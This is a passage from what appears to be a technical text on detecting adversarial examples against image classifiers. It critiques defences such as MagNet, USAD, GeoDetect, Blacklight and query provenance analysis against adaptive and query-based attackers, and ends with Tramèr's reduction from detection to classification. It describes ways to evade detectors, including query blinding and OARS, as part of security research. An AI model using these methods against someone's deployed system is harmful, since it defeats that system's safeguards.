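The last figure almost entirely reflects how often the attacker's autoencoder differs from MagNet's. The two match one time in eight, and 7/8 of 92.5% is about 81%. The test therefore shows that an image built to fool one autoencoder seldom fools another, but not what happens when an attacker tries to fool several at once. Meng and Chen also removed the detectors for this test because the attack they used could handle only one network, so the 81% measures the reformer alone.

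"MagNet: A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples" compares its pool of autoencoders to the possible keys of a cipher, which is secure because there are too many keys to try. But an almost correct key is useless against a well-designed cipher, whereas autoencoders trained on the same task and images have a lot in common. An attacker may be able to exploit what they share without knowing which one is in use.

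Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested MagNet with its detectors in place against an attacker who had never seen its parameters. The attacker trained his own collection of autoencoders, built images that fooled all of them together, and sent those images to MagNet.

| Images | Success rate against MagNet | Distortion without MagNet | Distortion with MagNet |
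|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet raised the distortion by 37% and 50%, but the altered CIFAR-10 images were still very close to the originals. Carlini and Wagner conclude that anyone who claims grey-box security should test it with images built against a copy of the defence. Testing with images built against an undefended classifier, as a static attacker would build them, gives little evidence of security against an attacker who can train a copy.

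The grey-box threat model gives the attacker the defender's training data, which the clerk does not have. Keeping the data secret may therefore protect an inspector more than keeping the parameters secret, although neither MagNet experiment measures this.

A similar defence called APE-GAN, which repairs images but has no detector, failed. Carlini and Wagner found that its repair step moved the adversarial images further from the originals, increasing the mean distance from 4.3 to 5.8. A component that helps with ordinary perturbations can increase the damage from an attack that was planned around it.

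### Making random choices

An attacker can learn or imitate a secret parameter, but cannot know a random choice that the inspector has not yet made. The dropout detector relies on this when it switches off neurons at random.

In 98% of attempts, Carlini and Wagner found an image that kept the wrong label under nearly every choice of neurons, but these images needed larger perturbations. On MNIST the distortion reached 3.68, which is almost enough for people to notice. On CIFAR-10 it reached 1.1, which they describe as a fivefold increase, though it is more than six times the 0.169 in the table above. The altered CIFAR-10 images still looked the same as the originals.

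They consider dropout the only one of the ten detectors that their attack did not completely break, and regard randomization as the most promising direction for further work. Randomization forced the attack to use several times as much distortion, so it would stop only those additional attackers who can add enough distortion to evade the detector without randomization but not enough to evade it with randomization.

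Randomness also has a drawback for the inspector if the attacker can try again. Suppose the inspector picks one of eight autoencoders at random for each photograph, and the attacker has a picture that gets past exactly one of them. A single attempt has a 12.5% chance of success, but if he sends the same picture 20 times, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. If the inspector had picked one autoencoder at random and kept using it, there would be an 87.5% chance that the picture never got through. An inspector that makes random choices therefore needs to limit repeated attempts or make the same choice whenever it receives the same picture.

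### When a failed attack means little

The dropout detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first full-knowledge attack because the quantity the attack tried to reduce varied so widely in scale that gradient descent made little progress. After Carlini and Wagner replaced it with one that was easier to minimize, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

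Rounding can cause a similar problem. Suppose a detector's score is 0.8 − 2a, where a is the change to one pixel and can be at most 0.2, and the inspector rejects scores above 0.5. The slope is −2, so the attacker learns at once to increase a. At a = 0.2 the score is 0.4 and the image passes.

Now suppose the inspector rounds the score to the nearest 0.1 before using it. The rounded score is flat nearly everywhere, so its gradient is zero, and a gradient attack stays at a = 0. A tester who ran only this attack would report that it never succeeds, even though the image with a = 0.2 still scores 0.4 and passes. An attacker who knows about the rounding can follow the gradient of the unrounded score toward that image.

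Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave this problem its usual name in their 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

They also list signs that a gradient attack failed because it was weak, rather than because the defence was strong. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one step, and an attacker who can see the parameters should do at least as well as one who cannot. With an unlimited budget, an attack on a classifier should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole image. A test that breaks any of these rules provides little evidence about the defence.

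One adversarial image that fools the classifier and passes the inspector proves that such images exist, but a thousand failed attempts prove only that one search method did not find them. Success rates for adaptive attacks are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, and detection rates against those attacks are upper bounds on the inspector's worst-case detection rate.

### Can a saliency map stay normal while the label changes?

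To get past Ko and Lim's inspector, an adaptive attacker who wants the label y\* needs an image that the classifier labels y\* and whose saliency map the autoencoder for y\* can reconstruct well enough.

An attacker who turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 can let the map change, as long as the resulting map would be ordinary for an 8.

An attacker may be able to control the label and the map separately, even though both come from the same scores. The map records the slope of a score, and a slope can change a great deal while the score barely moves. Suppose a score depends on one pixel's brightness, a, as 0.01 × sin(100a). The score stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope is 1 at a = 0 and about −1 at a = 0.031. A change of about 3% in brightness therefore reverses that pixel's entry in the map and leaves the score almost unchanged.

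Real networks behave enough like this for attackers to exploit it. *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) shows that a perturbation too small to notice can make an image's explanation resemble almost any chosen picture, while the network's output stays nearly the same. The paper attributes this to the strong curvature of the function the network computes.

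In their experiment, they kept the label and changed the map, whereas the attacker here has to change the label and produce a map that suits the new label. Their result shows that an attacker can steer the map, but not that he can also change the label within the same small budget. The inspector's autoencoder accepts a whole family of maps, which helps him. But an altered 3 still has the shape of a 3, and its map may keep traces of that shape that the autoencoder for 8s cannot reconstruct.

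Misleading gradients are a particular danger in testing this inspector. To adjust the map, a gradient attack must compute how the slopes change, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which makes them exactly linear within small regions. The slopes are constant inside each region, so the gradient of the map is little or no help in finding how to change it. A simple attack could fail for this reason alone and make the inspector look secure. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided the problem by using a smooth approximation to ReLU while they searched for the perturbation.

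Smoothing the network has also been found to make its explanations harder to manipulate. An inspector could compute its explanations from a smoothed copy of the classifier, which would limit how much a small perturbation can change them. The smoothed copy would also give the attacker more useful gradients, so a designer would have to test whether the change helps overall.

Ko and Lim tested only static attackers, so their results don't show whether the inspector withstands attackers who know how it works. A convincing test would use a smooth substitute for ReLU to attack the classifier's label and the inspector's reconstruction error together, and would report how often the resulting inputs pass the inspector at a stated false-positive rate.

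### Batches of images: USAD

Since 2017, tests against adaptive attackers have become normal in papers on detection. Three papers from 2026 show how much the results still depend on what the attacker is allowed to know and do.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) returns to testing a whole batch of images. It argues that MMD, the older statistic, is sensitive mainly to shifts in the average and misses other traces of an attack. USAD combines two new statistics, both computed from one of the classifier's hidden layers.

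- Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the batch and a reference set of normal images are spread out.
- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) adds random noise to each image and compares how the hidden values respond.

The inspector flags a batch if the combined statistic is larger than in 95% of random reshufflings of the batch and the reference set. This keeps the false-positive rate at about 5% per batch. The adaptive attacker tries to fool the classifier and shrink the statistic at the same time. The table gives the share of adversarial batches flagged on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. In each adaptive row, the attack targets the statistic named in that row.

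| Statistic | Attacker | 10 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | Static | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VD | Adaptive | 18.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD | Static | 48.6% | 95.8% | 100% |
| PCD | Adaptive | 38.8% | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD (both) | Static | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD (both) | Adaptive | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

Testing only against static attackers would have favored VD, which is perfect against them even with ten images, while PCD misses half of the batches. But PCD is better against adaptive attackers at every batch size. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can easily hide the change in spread, but cannot easily make an image that is stable under noise and still fools the classifier.

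The combined test does far better than either part, which might be because the attacker has to satisfy both at once or because the combined statistic is harder for a gradient attack to reduce. One way to find out would be to run the images built against VD alone through the full test. If USAD caught fewer than 81.8% of those batches, the attack in the table would not be the strongest available.

The larger restriction on the attacker is that the batches in this comparison appear to consist entirely of adversarial images, whereas a real attacker can send his among normal ones. With static PGD and batches of 50, USAD flagged 90% of batches that were 40% adversarial, but only 35% of batches that were 20% adversarial. The clerk needs only one photograph, which is 2% of a batch of 50. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the detection rate falls towards the false-positive rate as the share of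 adversarial images shrinks.

At a false-positive rate of 5% per batch, the inspector would also raise about 50 false alarms a month if it checked the door's 10,000 monthly photographs in batches of ten. After each alarm, somebody would have to work out which of the ten pictures, if any, was suspicious. The adaptive results support using USAD to notice a sustained attack, but they give little reason to rely on it against a single picture.

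### A hidden reference batch: GeoDetect

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) protects models that link images with text. These models turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. GeoDetect compares a new image's embedding with those of a reference batch of normal images. One version, k-NN, uses the average distance to the nearest neighbours in the batch. Another, LID, estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

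The adaptive attacker knows the model, the type of detector, the score and the rule for setting the threshold. He does not have the inspector's reference batch, so he builds his images with a different one. The table gives the AUC for attacks on the image alone, on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. The L∞ budget is 8/255.

| Model | k-NN, static | k-NN, adaptive | LID, static | LID, adaptive |
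|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.9999 | 0.6782 | 0.9845 | 0.8381 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.0000 | 0.6116 | 0.9937 | 0.3156 |
| ALBEF | 0.9975 | 0.5138 | 0.9499 | 0.7178 |
| TCL | 0.9610 | 0.5127 | 0.9088 | 0.7715 |

The k-NN results do not support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust and still reliably separates adversarial from normal images. The k-NN detector's AUC is 0.51 for ALBEF and TCL, hardly better than guessing, although it was close to perfect for ALBEF when the attacker was static. LID does better, apart from one result well below 0.5. On a second dataset, COCO, its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.93 against the same attack, compared with 0.68 to 0.74 for k-NN.

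The higher LID figures have a different weakness. For an attack on the part of ALBEF that combines image and text, LID's AUC on Flickr30k was 0.7426 against the static version and 0.8983 against the adaptive version. The same thing happened in five of the 20 comparisons for LID. But an attacker who knows about the detector can always use the static attack if it works better, so this knowledge should never make him easier to catch. Part of the difference may come from the setup, because the adaptive tests on ALBEF and TCL used smaller reference batches than the static ones. If the setup doesn't explain all of it, the adaptive attack made poor use of information about the detector, and LID's AUC against a better attack could be much lower.

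Keeping the reference batch secret seems to have given k-NN little protection on Flickr30k, since the attack brought two models down to chance without access to that batch. This is not surprising, because neighbours from one batch of ordinary photographs are a fair substitute for neighbours from another, much as 5% of the training data was enough to imitate the kernel-density detector.

GeoDetect also includes a theorem that adversarial embeddings are, on average, further from normal embeddings than normal embeddings are from each other. The proof assumes that the attacker pushes the embedding as far as possible from the distribution of normal embeddings. This is reasonable for a static attacker, but an adaptive attacker tries to keep the distance small, so the theorem does not cover adaptive attacks.

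### A second network as verifier

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network, the verifier, to give the right label even when an attack has fooled the classifier. The classifier labels each new image, and the inspector computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the verifier gives that label. If the classifier labels an image as the manager and the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.03, the score is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. The inspector rejects the image if the score exceeds the threshold for that label, which is set so that about 5% of normal images exceed it.

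The verifier's training includes images built to fool both networks and to imitate the target label's "activation signature", a pattern of hidden-layer values that distinguishes real members of a class from images altered to look like members. The inspector does not use these signatures after training.

The attacker in the tests appears to have full knowledge and access, and attacks the classifier and the verifier's score directly. The bypass rate in the table is the share of images that got past the verifier, out of those that made the classifier choose the attacker's label.

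| Images | Bypass rate, L∞ budget of 8/255 | Bypass rate, L2 budget of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 (ten kinds of object) | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The L∞ column comes from PGD, the attack used in training. Two other L∞ attacks, not used in training, gave nearly the same rates, between 57.1% and 57.5% on CIFAR-10. The failures are therefore less likely to be due to a quirk of one algorithm. However, all three attacks use gradients of the same score, so a misleading gradient would affect them all.

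The L2 attack uses a different algorithm, and on CIFAR-10 its L2 limit of 3.0 is looser than the L∞ budget, which allows an L2 distortion of at most 1.7. STL-10 images are larger, at 96 pixels on a side, so the L∞ budget allows an L2 distortion of about 5.2 and the limit of 3.0 is the tighter one. This may explain why the L2 attack did worse on STL-10 and far better on the other two datasets.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far claim that the verifier beats simpler detectors under direct L∞ attacks, and they acknowledge that it is weak against L2 attacks. Their tests support this comparison, provided the attacks on the simpler detectors were equally thorough. The figures are less encouraging as a measure of security, because more than half of the successful L∞ attacks passed the inspector, and a better attack could only raise that share. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier caught 21.5% of the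 PGD images on CIFAR-10.

Tests that removed parts of the method showed that most of the benefit came from training against an adaptive attacker. The signatures mainly helped the verifier label normal images correctly. Metzen and colleagues had a similar result nine years earlier, when the same kind of training raised their detector's performance from near chance to above 70%. Both used perturbations limited in the L∞ norm during training, and the verifier's results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN suggest that the protection may not extend to an attacker with a different budget.

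## Attackers who can only send queries

Suppose the clerk has only the phone app and doesn't know the face classifier's parameters. He has black-box access to the classifier, meaning he can send a photograph to the door and see the response. He has to try different photographs to find one that fools the classifier, and an inspector that stores earlier photographs may detect these attempts.

### Scores, labels and surrogates

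If the app shows scores, the clerk can measure a gradient instead of computing it. Say his photograph scores 0.060 for the manager, and 0.062 after he brightens one pixel value by 0.01. The slope for that value is about 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. An image the size of a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so measuring each slope separately would take over 3,000 queries for a single gradient. NES, a common attack, saves queries by adding random noise to the whole image n times and estimating the gradient as

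(1/nσ) Σ S(x + σδᵢ) δᵢ,

where S is the score, δᵢ is a random noise pattern and σ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the score get more weight in the sum.

If the app shows only a label, the clerk learns nothing from most small changes to his photograph, because the app nearly always still returns his own name. Label-only attacks therefore start with a picture that already gets the manager's name, such as a portrait of the manager, and move it towards the clerk's photograph while keeping that label. The boundary attack alternates small steps towards the photograph with random sideways steps, and keeps only the steps that preserve the label. A label-only version of NES estimates a score by sending many near-copies of an image and counting how many get the manager's name. If 3 copies out of 50 do, the estimate is 0.06. With the default settings, estimating one gradient takes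 200 queries.

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran several such attacks on an undefended classifier of celebrity faces. A targeted attack that used scores needed 6,737 queries on average, while two targeted attacks that used only labels needed 3,948 and 7,956, so hiding the scores did not reliably increase the number of queries needed. At the earlier threat model's limit of 20 photographs a day, even 3,948 queries would take the clerk more than six months. A cap on queries is itself a defence, though few online services could set one that low.

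An attacker can also send ordinary portraits to a face-recognition classifier, train a surrogate model on the names it returns, and run a gradient attack against the surrogate on his own computer. If he already has enough labelled portraits, he can train the surrogate on those and send no queries until the adversarial picture is finished.

The searches and the surrogate attack send very different sets of queries. A search sends many similar images because each step is small and because the attacker learns the local slope only by trying points close together. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive queries from several attacks on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of normal images. The portraits that train a surrogate can differ from each other as much as any other portraits, and the many similar images from the gradient attack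 stay on the clerk's computer.

### Judging a sequence

A stateful inspector, which compares each input with earlier ones, looks for signs that somebody is searching for an adversarial input, so it can raise an alarm before one exists. Most of the queries in a search are not adversarial themselves, and the final image may look normal to every detector described so far. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the usual parts:

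- a query store, which holds a record of recent inputs;
- a feature extractor, which turns each input into a short description, so that the inspector need not store or compare whole images;
- a similarity rule, which measures how close a new description is to the stored ones;
- a threshold, which sets how close is too close;
- an action, such as rejecting the query or banning the account.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner present an early inspector of this kind for a service that requires an account and returns only labels. They accept that it cannot detect an attack prepared offline, and suggest combining it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the success rate of one targeted transfer attack from 18.8% to 1.0%, but raised the classifier's error rate on normal images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

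Blacklight, the system that Li, Shan and colleagues designed, makes a different choice for every part.

| Part | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Query store | One per account | One for all accounts, emptied every day or two |
| Feature extractor | A neural network that outputs 256 numbers | 50 hashes |
| Similarity rule | Mean distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | Hashes shared with the closest earlier query |
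| Threshold | A distance that flags 0.1% of training images | More than 25 shared hashes |
| Action | Ban the account | Reject the query |

### One store per account

Chen and colleagues extract features with a similarity encoder, a network trained to give similar descriptions to an image and to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it. They chose k = 50 neighbours because a larger k allows a looser threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the benefit levels off at about 50. The inspector cannot flag anything until an account has sent more than 50 queries.

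"Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks" measures security by the number of accounts an attacker loses before succeeding. It assumes that each account requires something hard to get in bulk, such as a valid phone number. Against an unmodified boundary attack on CIFAR-10, the inspector raised 288 alarms over an average of 14,720 queries, or one every 51 queries. This is the fastest rate possible when the inspector compares each query with its k = 50 nearest earlier queries. The attack still succeeded every time, so the inspector only increased the number of accounts the attacker needed.

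An attacker who knows about the inspector can disguise his queries. In what Chen and colleagues call query blinding, the attacker alters each image before sending it, so that it should get the same label but look different to the inspector. The most effective version they tested used a neural network to make the alterations. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 alarms on average. When they replaced the inspector's encoder with a plain L2 distance between images, the same attack triggered only 12.

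This works only if the encoder stays secret. An attacker who had it could search offline for alterations that change the encoder's output without changing the label, much as an attacker with a detector's parameters can lower its score. Without the encoder, an attacker learns only whether and when the inspector bans an account.

Chen and colleagues estimate how much an attacker can learn from whether queries trigger a ban. In the best strategy they describe, the attacker sends 50 queries, then more that each have about a 1 in 18 chance of triggering a ban. Each of these later queries gives the attacker about 0.31 bits of information (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds). The attacker can send 18 of them on average before being banned, so each account yields about 18 × 0.31 = 5.6 bits and takes about 68 queries. The description of a single image contains 256 numbers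 of 16 bits each, or 4,096 bits, so learning that much would take about 730 accounts. Chen and colleagues expect an attack on the encoder to need thousands.

Their estimate covers only what the bans reveal. An attacker who has read the paper could also train an encoder by the same method and practise on it, and Chen and colleagues suggest using surrogate encoders to improve the blinding attack. This seems a greater danger than the 5.6 bits, because secret parameters gave MagNet and several other detectors little protection against an attacker with a copy.

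### One store for all accounts

Storing each account's queries separately works only if accounts are expensive. The boundary attack's 14,720 queries, divided among 295 accounts, come to fewer than 50 each, too few to trigger the inspector's alarm. If accounts cost a dollar each, the attack costs about $300. Li, Shan and colleagues assume that attackers can get unlimited accounts and continue an attack across them. Their defense, Blacklight, therefore ignores who sent a query and compares it with queries from all accounts.

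To do this quickly, Blacklight reduces each image to a fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, so most small changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in a line and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. It adds a secret random value, called a salt, to each run and computes a hash, a scrambled number that changes completely if any value in the run changes.
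4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes.

If an attacker changes one pixel value enough to survive the rounding, at most 20 of the 3,053 runs change. On average, that affects a third of one hash out of the fingerprint's 50, so the new image still shares almost all its hashes with the old one. The salt serves the same purpose as the secret encoder but is easier to protect. An attacker who builds a copy of Blacklight with a different salt will keep hashes from different runs than the inspector does, and the inspector can choose a new salt whenever it empties the store.

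Li, Shan and colleagues tested both inspectors on CIFAR-10 against five attacks. The attackers continued after each detection without adapting their queries.

| Attack | Queries detected: Chen and colleagues | Queries detected: Blacklight | Attack success: Chen and colleagues | Attack success: Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
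| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO, scores | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump, labels | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The older inspector's detection rates are low because of its design. It empties an account's store after each alarm and then needs 50 more queries before it can raise another, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or 2%. That is enough if the attacker loses an account with each alarm, but not if accounts are free. The table therefore shows which inspector to use against an attacker with free accounts, but it is of little use for choosing one against an attacker who has to pay for them.

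Rejection also gives the attacker more information than a delayed ban would, because he finds out immediately which queries were too similar.

### Normal users who resemble each other

Chen and colleagues set their false-positive rate by assuming that users send training images in random order, but real users often send similar pictures. A manager who opens the server room every morning sends nearly the same photograph each time, and a security camera sends thousands of nearly identical stills. If users share one store of past queries, two employees who photograph the same object can also trigger each other's alarms.

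Li, Zhang and colleagues treated every frame of 100 YouTube videos of faces as a query. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of the frames, and PIHA, a similar inspector that uses a different kind of hash, flagged 23.66%. Li, Shan and colleagues had reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Blacklight on ordinary test images. They argue that false positives do little harm when the inspector only rejects a query. This is reasonable if the sender can try a different picture, which some cameras cannot do.

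Hooda and colleagues give a formal limit on the trade-off between detection and false positives, which is easiest to follow when each input is a single number. Normal inputs cluster around whole numbers, and the feature extractor rounds each input to the nearest one. The inspector flags an input that rounds to the same number as an earlier one. A false positive happens when a normal input strays far enough from the centre of its cluster to round to a different number. The attacker takes a normal input and adds random noise with standard deviation β. Then

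detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false-positive rate),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first bracket is the chance that the noise carries an input from the centre of its cluster across a rounding boundary.

With β = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the inspector can detect at most 68.6% of the attacker's queries. Increasing the false-positive rate to 10% raises this limit only to 71.4%. If the attacker doubles the noise, the limit at a 1% false-positive rate falls to 38.9%. In this model, the spread of the attacker's queries affects the limit far more than the false-positive rate does.

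Hooda and colleagues extend the result to any feature extractor that multiplies distances by a factor between K_L and K_U. The inspector flags a query if its features are within τ of a stored query's features. If the false-positive rate is held at α, τ can be at most K_U × M/(1 − α), where M is the average distance between normal inputs. The inspector can detect a query only if the attacker's noise is no longer than τ/K_L, which is at most (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α).

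This limit is generous against ordinary attacks, whose queries are much closer together than normal images are. It becomes a constraint when the attacker spreads the queries out. In tests with Blacklight's and PIHA's feature extractors, Hooda and colleagues found that a higher detection rate always meant more false positives, and that more widely spread queries worsened this trade-off. Spreading the queries out also gives the attacker a poorer estimate of the local slope, so the search may fail.

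### Linking queries into a graph

In 2023, Feng and colleagues defeated earlier stateful inspectors, including Blacklight and PIHA, with an adaptive query attack called OARS. It uses the inspector's rejections to estimate how similar queries can be before they are rejected.

Li, Zhang and colleagues responded with query provenance analysis (QPA), which examines whole groups of queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if they are similar enough, and uses their similarity as the link's weight. Linked queries form a graph, whose anomaly score is the total weight of its links. An attacker can keep each link just weak enough to pass Blacklight, but hundreds of weak links still add up to a high score. A statistical test picks out graphs with unusually high scores, and a neural network then classifies each one as an attack or not based on its structure.

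The table gives the average success rate of adaptive attackers over six attacks and up to four image collections.

| Attacker | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query blinding | 7.79% | 7.72% | 0.29% |
| OARS | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

QPA's false-positive rate on the video frames was 0.23%. It was better than the older inspectors at both stopping adaptive attacks and accepting similar normal images. Adjusting Blacklight's threshold could not have improved both.

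Some results were weaker than the averages. On CIFAR-10, two of the OARS attacks succeeded 20% and 18% of the time, because for some images they needed fewer than ten queries. QPA examines only graphs with more than 15 queries, so it cannot stop an attack that short. The neural network was also trained on examples of each attack algorithm, so the results are weaker evidence about new ones. OARS was designed to beat inspectors that compare a query with its nearest neighbour. An attacker who knew about the graphs might try to keep his queries from forming a large one, and the paper does not test this directly.

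QPA empties its store every 24 hours, so an attacker could stop at the first rejection and continue the next day. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would take 333 days. They divide the average length of an attack, 6,721 queries, by the roughly 20 queries that QPA needs to detect one. But attacks vary greatly in length. SurFree, an untargeted label-only attack, needed an average of 167 queries on CIFAR-10, and QPA took about 45 to detect it. By the same calculation, an attacker using SurFree would finish in four days.

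### Looking for drift in the scores

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a different kind of evidence, the pattern of the classifier's scores across queries. Stills from a camera look alike, but their scores should vary roughly at random. During an attack the scores tend to drift, because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier results. The probability of the original label might go 0.91, 0.89, 0.92, 0.90 for stills and 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 for an attack. The inspector can use this evidence even when users see only labels, because it has access to the classifier's full output.

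The method has two phases. The first groups similar queries into sequences, using hashes as Blacklight does but with coarser and partly random rounding. Once a sequence contains at least 15 queries, the second phase applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether earlier values in a series help to predict later ones. The inspector flags the sequence if the p-value is below 0.025. Because the second phase can rule out benign sequences, the first can use a looser threshold.

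Lee and colleagues tested this on sequences of 50 queries. The table shows how many of 100 sequences each inspector flagged on ImageNet. The researchers tuned the second version of Blacklight for the highest overall accuracy.

| Sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 76 | 0 | 0 |
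| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning eliminated Blacklight's false alarms, but the tuned version missed more than half of the attacks. The two-phase method avoided both problems here. It did less well when Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among thousands of normal images and stills. On ImageNet, it then had an average true-positive rate of 100% (after rounding) and a false-positive rate of 6%, which would mean about 600 false alarms a month at the server-room door. Results may also depend on the footage, since scores could drift without any attack as somebody walks toward the camera.

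Lee and colleagues argue that adaptive attackers are not a serious threat, because the first phase is so strict that getting past it takes enough noise to ruin the attack. They ran OARS versions of two attacks against the first phase, on 20 images from each dataset, and neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the same attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time.

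The CIFAR-10 half of this test is hard to interpret because the attacks also failed every time against Blacklight. Li, Zhang and colleagues had found that OARS versions of the same two attacks beat Blacklight on that dataset 82% and 98% of the time. The settings may have differed, but if the attacks in this test could not beat an inspector with a known weakness, their failure against another inspector is little evidence that it is more robust.

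The argument also covers only one of the inspector's two phases. The inspector raises an alarm only if both phases detect something suspicious, so an attacker needs to get past only one of them. He could let the first phase detect that his queries are similar and try only to keep the scores from drifting. Lee and colleagues did not test this attack, so their results support the method against attackers who hide the similarity of their queries, but not against those who hide the drift.

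## What a fully robust inspector would imply

Failed attacks never prove that an inspector is secure, because a better attack may succeed. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) offers a way to judge a detection claim without building an attack. He proves that one can turn a detector robust to all perturbations up to distance ε into a classifier that is equally robust up to ε/2. This classifier may be far too slow to run. Even so, researchers know roughly how good the best robust classifiers are, so a detector that implies a much better one deserves suspicion.

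### Robust risk with detection

Tramèr treats the target classifier and its inspector as a single system, f. For each input, f outputs either a label or the symbol ⊥, which means that the inspector rejected the input. On a normal input x with true label y, the system fails if either of these is true:

- f(x) ≠ y, so the system mislabels or rejects the unaltered input;
- f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, so at least one altered version gets through with a wrong label.

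The robust risk with detection at distance ε is the probability that the system fails on a randomly drawn normal input. The robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk. For a classifier that cannot reject inputs, the robust risk with detection is the ordinary robust risk.

Suppose the company tests its system on ten photographs. The inspector rejects one unaltered photograph, the classifier mislabels another, and two more have altered versions that the inspector accepts and the classifier mislabels. The risk is 4/10, so the robust accuracy with detection is 60%.

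Rejecting a normal input counts as an error, which rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything. An inspector that did so would stop every attack, but its risk would be 100%.

### Building the slow classifier

Given a possibly altered input x′, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run f on x′. If f gives a label, output that label.
2. If f rejects x′, search for any input z within ε/2 of x′ that f accepts, and output f(z).
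3. If no such z exists, output a random label.

Suppose, for example, that each photograph is a single number. Normal photographs of the clerk are 3 and those of the manager are 7. The system labels anything below 4 as the clerk and anything above 6 as the manager, and rejects everything else. With a budget of ε = 3, an attacker can move the clerk's photograph anywhere from 0 to 6, where the system either labels it correctly or rejects it. The same is true of the manager's photograph, so the robust risk with detection is zero.

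The slow classifier should then withstand changes of up to 1.5. If the attacker moves the clerk's photograph from 3 to 4.5, the system rejects it and the slow classifier searches from 3 to 6. The accepted values in that range all lie below 4 and get the clerk's name. If the attacker could move the photograph to 5, the search would run from 3.5 to 6.5 and might find 6.2, which gets the manager's name.

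The general proof takes any normal input x on which f does not fail at distance ε, and any x′ within ε/2 of x.

- If f accepts x′, its label must be y, because x′ is within ε of x.
- If f rejects x′, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and f accepts it. The search may find a different input z, but the triangle inequality gives D(x, z) ≤ D(x, x′) + D(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Since f accepts z, its label for z must also be y.

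The slow classifier is therefore right whenever f does not fail, so its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than f's risk at ε. The second case depends on the rule about normal inputs, because the search might find nothing if f could reject x without penalty.

The search makes the classifier slow. For an MNIST digit and a detector with an L∞ budget of 0.1, it covers at least 13⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁸⁷³. A gradient method might find an accepted image quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to. The construction needs no extra training data, however, because it uses f unchanged.

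Known limits on classifiers also carry over to detectors. If no classifier can reach a certain robust accuracy at distance ε on some task, no detector can reach it at 2ε without giving up accuracy on normal inputs. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but his theorem supports only 2ε.)

### Codes that detect and correct errors

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can handle transmission errors. A simple code sends each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If one or two bits flip, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver can detect the error.

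To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. This works for one error, since 001 is closer to 000 than to 111. But two errors turn 000 into 011, and the receiver wrongly picks 111. A normal photograph corresponds to a valid message, and a perturbation corresponds to the errors. The code corrects half as many errors as it detects, for the same reason that the slow classifier withstands half the distance.

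### From a classifier back to a detector

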